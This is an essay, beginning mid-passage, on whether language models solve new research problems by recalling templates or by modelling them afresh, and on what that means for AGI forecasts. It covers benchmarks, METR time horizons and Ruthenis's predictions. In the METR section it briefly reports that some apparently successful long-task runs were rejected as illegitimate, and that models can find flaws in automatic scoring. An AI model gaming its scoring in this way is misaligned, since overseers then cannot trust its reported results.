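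| Model | Right approach (%) | Whether it happens (%) | Proposed method (out of 10) | Average error in date (months late) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 5.04 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9 | 52.6 | 4.02 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 51.9 | 3.26 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4 | 45.3 | 3.49 | 4.9 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | – | – |

GPT-5.4 was good at recognizing the right approach among four options but much worse at proposing it. Its proposals scored 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the method scientists actually used, up from 2.2 for GPT-4o. Between those two models, scores rose more for specific detail, from 2.9 to 6.2, and for novelty, from 2.4 to 4.9. Proposals scored higher on feasibility than on similarity, with feasibility scores ranging from 4.8 to 6.0 across the models.

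One question was about making opioid painkillers safer. GPT-5.4 chose drugs that activate the opioid receptor only weakly, because past evidence supported that strategy. The actual advance used drugs that favour one direction of a chemical exchange at the receptor. Choosing the best-supported existing strategy is sensible, but a solver with only familiar patterns would choose it too, so one such error cannot show whether GPT-5.4 recalled a template or built a new model of the problem. A low similarity score also does not prove that a proposal is bad, because a problem can have several good solutions.

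The yes-or-no questions are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 scored 49.1% on new advances and about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, though it had presumably read about some of the older ones. The questions are therefore probably measuring something besides foresight. Many of them concern one narrow finding or a slightly altered version of it, which could be a large part of the problem. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 scored only 3.8 points higher on the older advances, so it was probably relying mostly on general scientific knowledge rather than recalling particular papers.

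### Training only on old text

A withheld answer stops being useful once people publish it, as happened with the method Epoch AI used. A more lasting design is to train a model from scratch on text from before a certain date, then give it a problem that people solved later. The test can use any discovery in history, and nobody has to keep the answer secret.

According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has proposed an ambitious version of this test. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

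Much of what general relativity drew on already existed in 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Joining these ideas would be recombination, but Einstein also had to find the equations that relate curvature to matter, which no earlier text contained.

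The theory also predicts different numbers from the physics of 1911, just as the two methods in Luchins's experiment gave different amounts of water. In 1911, Einstein calculated that the sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. General relativity predicts about 1.75. A language model that only extended the older argument should give about 0.83. If it gave 1.75 and could derive it, it would have gone beyond that argument, unless the answer had leaked into its training data.

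Leaks of modern knowledge would be difficult to prevent. A scan of an old book may include a modern preface, and a library may record the wrong date. Developers often use newer models to write the examples that teach a model to hold a conversation, and those examples can contain modern knowledge. The experimenter can also give away the central idea, for example by asking the model whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time.

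Failure would not be conclusive either, because so little old text survives in digital form. In late 2025, a group at the universities of Zurich and Cologne introduced Ranke-4B, a family of models built to study how people in the past wrote and thought. Each model has 4 billion weights and was trained from scratch on about 80 billion tokens of historical text, which ends in 1913 for the earliest version. Alibaba's Qwen3 models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, 450 times as many. A model as small as Ranke-4B would be unlikely to derive general relativity even if the training method were sound.

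A later cutoff would make the test fairer. A model trained only on text from before 2016 could have far more material to learn from, including the polynomial technique behind the cap-set proof but not the proof itself. Experimenters could ask it for a tighter upper limit on the size of cap sets and check its answer by computer. If it found the same proof, they would know that it had connected the technique to the problem by itself. The same result from any current model would not show this, because the model may have read the solution.

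## What the distinction does to forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress usually start from tasks that models can already do, many of which resemble something in the training data. To predict how models will do at new research, a forecaster also has to assume something about how they handle unfamiliar problems. If they mainly reuse solution templates, progress should slow on problems that no template fits, but it may not if they can build a new model of the problem.

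### Points and their neighbourhoods

In *A Bear Case*, a forecast published in March 2025, the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis argued that the methods then in use would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

Ruthenis treated problems as points in a space, with similar problems close together. A person who can solve one problem can usually solve the ones around it, and people tend to assume the same of a language model. Ruthenis thought a model could solve only the problems whose solutions were in its training data, plus their immediate neighbours. On this view, models seem to generalize much further than they do because people don't know enough about what is in the training data.

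Long projects should then be especially hard for a model. A large program gradually accumulates details that exist nowhere else, until the model's initial templates no longer fit. A model could keep improving on benchmarks by learning more templates without getting much better at long, unfamiliar work. Ruthenis also expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable at particular tasks with easily checked results, but not to help much with other tasks.

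One weakness of this argument is that it does not define how large a neighbourhood is. Whatever problem a model solves, a sceptic can look for something similar in the training data and decide that the problem fell within the neighbourhood. Ruthenis partly made up for this by publishing predictions that events could contradict.

### How the predictions turned out

Ruthenis expected the evidence to make rival views look much less likely by the end of 2025. For most of that year, it seemed to. FutureSearch, a company that worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, reports that its fellow forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, two of them to about 2029 and 2032. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 people still found AI agents too unreliable to use. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and by December programmers were leaving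 it to work alone on sizeable projects.

Two weaknesses that Ruthenis pointed out have since shrunk. Agents playing games used to get stuck in loops. AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, and that Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. Software agents also used to fail when a program became complicated. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes two software projects that would each take a person 3 to 30 years. With an hour or two of human preparation and some reminders, the models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality.

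Ruthenis overestimated AI progress on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, predicting that models would probably beat it by the end of 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, which Epoch AI then declared saturated. Ruthenis also predicted that GPT-5 and its successors would bring "nothing paradigm-shifting". That prediction is harder to score because it referred to planned increases in computing power, which OpenAI's version numbers have not followed. Still, it fits poorly with AI's results in mathematics in 2026.

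The prediction about easily checked tasks has held up best. In January 2026, Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would do that year, and by mid-August progress in mathematics was well ahead of them. Models had solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Cotra had given only a 20% chance that AI would write a paper good enough for a leading journal, and models' research results had met that prediction at least in spirit. Progress in practical organizing roughly matched Cotra's modest predictions. It was unclear whether an agent could plan a child's birthday party from start to finish, and none was close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests. A computer can check a proof but not whether a wedding went well. A wedding also involves months of dealing with other people, so ease of checking may not be the only reason for the difference.

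Ruthenis made an exception for mathematics, writing that if AI solved it, the consequences would be hard to estimate and "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". Ruthenis did not expect that to happen, and others had similar doubts. After AI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. The proof arrived 16 months later. Litt's remark was more a caution about the evidence at the time than a prediction, since he had added that some of the obstacles might soon disappear.

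AI cannot settle every mathematical question. But the Riemann hypothesis can hardly count as an immediate neighbour of a solved problem if specialists failed to settle it in more than 160 years. Ruthenis's picture is wrong for mathematics unless the neighbourhoods are so large that they hardly limit what a model can do. It is still unclear whether the picture is also wrong for work that is harder to check.

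### Has a model ever had an idea?

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) argues that AGI forecasts depend on whether language models can do general reasoning, defined as careful step-by-step thinking that also works in new situations. If they can't, and neither larger models nor added software can fix the problem, AGI requires at least one more major breakthrough. If they can, making them larger might be enough, and AGI could be only a few years away.

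The essay's evidence against the models included disguised Blocksworld, the ARC puzzles and a set of scheduling problems. This evidence soon weakened. A commenter noticed that one scheduling problem couldn't be solved because the text left out a travel time. Four months later, o1-preview's results on disguised Blocksworld convinced the author that models were probably more capable of general reasoning than the author had thought. The author had also given a 10% chance that language models would reach 85% on ARC by themselves before systems that combined them with other software did. This arguably happened within months, when a preview of o3 passed 85%.

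The essay also mentions a simpler explanation from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, that the failures come from small errors adding up over many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Cutting a model's error rate from 5% to 1% per step would raise its success rate on a 15-step task from about 46% to 86%, without any new kind of ability. Wiblin gives much the same explanation for why agents suddenly became useful in late 2025.

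In early 2025, Cole Wyeth made a stronger claim, that language models had produced no new insight in any area of science. The AI researcher Abram Demski asked for counterexamples and offered a second-hand story about a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that worked. The chemist searched for the idea elsewhere but could not find it. Demski thought a model might piece together such an idea from scattered facts. In one experiment, a model trained only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities could identify the city as Paris.

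Wyeth agreed that a proof of any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. One participant suggested FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that had found 512 cards containing no set in an eight-attribute version of the cap-set problem. Wyeth thought this was a poor example because the language model was only one part of a larger system, in which it generated millions of programs.

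Another participant replied that mathematicians also work partly by trial and error. They may think of five ways to generalize a result, reject four, find that the fifth fails too, and notice something useful along the way. If people give a model no credit for an insight until it can do the whole process alone, its progress will look like a sudden jump.

Models clearly met Wyeth's standard in 2026 by proving and disproving conjectures. But Wyeth mainly wanted to know whether they could produce new concepts, and the proofs are weaker evidence of that because specialists describe many of them as new combinations of known ideas.

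### When known methods are enough

A model that only recombines known methods might still do a lot of research, because people do much of theirs that way. In *The QMA Singularity* (September 2025), Aaronson described how GPT-5 had suggested a function that he and a colleague needed for a proof. He acknowledged that the function should have been obvious to them, and would have been if they had known more or asked an expert. But a model that can supply such ideas on request speeds up discovery as well as the writing of papers.

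In the comments on *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis objected that major inventions do not come from small improvements, since nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages. A commenter pointed to a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which participants cut the training time by a factor of 15. They did this with 21 separate innovations, each giving an average speed-up of about 14%. Redwood Research similarly reports that much current progress in AI comes from fairly uninteresting research, which a very fast engineer with mediocre judgement could do.

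How much this helps depends on how many research problems known methods can solve. Let c be the share of problems in some field that known methods cover, p the chance that a model solves a covered problem, and q the chance that it solves one of the others. The model's overall success rate is

c·p + (1 − c)·q.

Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. If known methods cover 95% of the problems on a benchmark, the model will score 86%. If they cover half the problems in a research field, it will solve 50% of the field's problems. The table shows how three kinds of improvement would change these made-up figures.

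| Improvement | Benchmark, c = 0.95 (%) | Research, c = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 50.0 |
| p rises from 0.9 to 0.99 | 94.6 | 54.5 |
| q rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| The model learns methods for half of the uncovered problems | 88.0 | 70.0 |

Greater reliability with known methods adds 8.6 points to the benchmark score but only 4.5 to success in research. A model that became three times as good at problems those methods don't cover would gain ten points in research but only one on the benchmark, too little for anyone to notice. A benchmark made of familiar problems can therefore exaggerate progress on unfamiliar ones, as Ruthenis worries, but it can also hide that progress.

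The last row shows that c can change too. It rises whenever a model learns a new method, whether from its developers or from a newly published paper. A model could get much better at research this way without building a problem model, but it would depend on others for the methods.

A research project usually contains many problems, which strengthens both sides' arguments. If a project has ten steps like the benchmark problems and all must succeed, the model will finish 0.86¹⁰, or 22%, of such projects. Raising p to 0.99 increases this to 57%, so reliability alone can make a big difference to long tasks. But if the model always succeeds on covered steps and always fails on the others, it will finish 60% of ten-step projects and only 0.6% of hundred-step projects, which is how Ruthenis expected long work to go wrong.

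Nobody has measured c for a real field, and problems do not divide neatly into covered and uncovered. The formula is useful mainly for showing which assumption a forecast depends on.

### A thousand attempts

A model can also make up for a low q by trying many times. If each attempt has the same chance q of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

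1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.001, at least one of a thousand independent attempts will succeed 63% of the time. A model that almost never solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt could therefore solve most problems of that kind, if it can make enough attempts and there is a way to identify the right answer.

The calculation fails if the low average comes from a few easy problems, because a model that always solves one problem in a thousand and never solves the rest gains nothing from more attempts.

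Real tasks seem to be somewhere in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of the tasks it always failed may be solvable in a hundred attempts, so Wiblin's conclusion that more attempts can help only with the mixed group is slightly too strong. METR normally runs each task six times, and a model that can solve a task 5% of the time will fail all six runs 74% of the time.

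Repeated attempts also require a good checker. Lean is close to ideal because it accepts essentially no false proofs. If one attempt in a thousand is right, a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers would let through about ten wrong answers for each right one. Someone would then have to find the right one by other means.

The participants in Demski's discussion considered an AI "co-scientist" that had proposed five hypotheses to a team of biologists, including one that the team had already confirmed but not yet published. A sceptic pointed out that if a model proposes enough hypotheses, one is likely to sound right to someone who already knows the answer. Without the team's experiments, nobody could have known which of the five to believe.

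The difference between recalling a template and building a problem model may matter less where answers are easy to check, because a language model that represents the problem poorly can keep trying until something works. Where checking takes a year-long experiment or an expert's judgement, the language model gets only a few attempts, so it has to represent the problem well enough to choose good ones.

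Redwood Research estimates that in March 2026, the best public models could complete about half of software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided that the results were easy to check and the task needed few new ideas. The models wrote tests for their own programs and revised the programs until they passed. When Redwood Research gave them an AI research task that people had already worked on heavily, they made only about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They had trouble finding good ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

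It is hard to estimate q from published successes unless the developer also reports the failures. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that OpenAI put the cost of its ten proofs at under $2,000 each but did not report how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Each solution cost up to $2,000 if OpenAI tried only those ten problems, but up to $200,000 if it tried a thousand. Either price might be good value for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for a decade, but ten solutions in a thousand attempts would mean that the model fails on 99% of such problems.

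### Extending the trend in task length

Many forecasts rely on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can handle. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then calculates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works on it.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and gives a doubling time of 129 days for models since 2023. If the trend continues, the horizon after d days will be

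12 × 2^(d/129) hours.

If the time horizon grows about sevenfold a year, it reaches 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, in the autumn of 2028. With METR's earlier estimate of seven months per doubling, it would take until 2030. This sensitivity to the growth rate helps explain why forecasts have moved so much. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) treats the recent pace as a sign that AGI is about three years away. According to FutureSearch, two of the *AI 2027* forecasters published a major update in April 2026, when the horizon was doubling every four months.

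Using this trend to forecast research assumes that long tasks differ from short ones mainly in length. In the formula, c stays the same as tasks get longer. This assumption may be reasonable for METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It is much less safe for research, where a project often takes years because nobody has a method for it.

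Redwood Research estimated that the horizon was about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's mixture of tasks. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, that difference equals about 18 months of progress. Horizons on open-ended research could be shorter than on METR's tasks by the same factor or more. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

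The data on long tasks are also thin. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it uses measured human times for only 5 of them and estimates for the rest. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate. Even automatic scoring can therefore accept bad answers, and a model that makes many attempts has more chances to find a flaw in the scoring.

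Despite these problems, the trend is strong evidence against Ruthenis's claim that models were still as bad at staying on course through long tasks as they were in the GPT-3.5 era.

### Learning on the job

Some sceptics think the missing ability is learning from experience. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that developers put a lot of effort into producing expert examples and practice environments for their models. He argues that a system with the core ability to learn would not need so much help. People can learn to operate a robot by remote control with very little training, so he thinks the lack of a similar learner, rather than the hardware, is holding robotics back.

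A language model's weights normally stay fixed after its release, so it remembers what it worked out last week only if that is in its current text, for example in notes. Suppose an unfamiliar problem comes up 20 times during a project, and the model has a 10% chance of solving it each time. Without notes, it will solve the problem about twice. A person with the same initial chance who remembers the method will solve it nearly every time after the first success, so the person's c grows during the project.

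Learning on the job is different from building a model of a problem. A solver could understand each problem perfectly and then forget it, or remember everything but only as templates. The first solver might do well on a single hard theorem but badly as an employee.

Wiblin gives one reason to doubt that the lack of continual learning is a serious obstacle. Agents improved dramatically in late 2025 even though, as far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on it. Another reply is that notes and other software can supply the missing memory. One commenter on *A Bear Case* compared a language model to a genius with severe amnesia who has trouble staying on task, and expected engineers to add the missing parts without a breakthrough.

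Games provide some support for this. GPT-6 Astra's notes helped it master unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, and Cotra thinks Claude Fable's 50 hours on *Pokémon FireRed* is close to what a typical ten-year-old would need. But the rules of a game may fit on a page, while an employee learns thousands of small facts about colleagues, customers and past mistakes. Wiblin reports that models still struggle to run real businesses, and he considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

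Patel's inference from the developers' efforts is weaker. People also spend years on exercises that teachers designed, and they can still learn on the job. Developers may build practice environments simply because it is the quickest way to sell a better product.

### Current forecasts

The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to derive general relativity from what was known in 1911, which suggests that the range includes inventing a major theory. His forecast therefore assumes that models will soon do well on problems that known methods do not cover, including some where a wrong idea may look promising for years. METR's trend provides little direct evidence for this. Most of the 2026 proofs also provide little, because a computer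 could check them.

In November, Digg reported that Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. Most people never invent a theory, so this forecast depends more on broad coverage and reliability than on invention. Someone who thinks models can only recombine known methods might accept Legg's forecast and reject Hassabis's. The argument about learning on the job is a bigger challenge to Legg's forecast, since ordinary people regularly learn new jobs.

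Redwood Research's forecast accounts for the difference between kinds of task. Its author raised the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, largely because of progress on easily checked software tasks. The estimate is not higher partly because most AI research does not consist of such tasks. It often requires expensive experiments, or good judgement about which ideas to test and what the results mean.

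Today's language models could help bring about AGI even if they can't make the conceptual advances it might require. A commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* thought the most likely route was for language models to automate the search for better algorithms and find a design that replaces language models. Ruthenis expected people to find such a design, probably in the 2030s. Models could speed up the search by running huge numbers of small experiments, which are easy to check. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and large tests are expensive, so someone would still have to judge which ideas to test at that scale.
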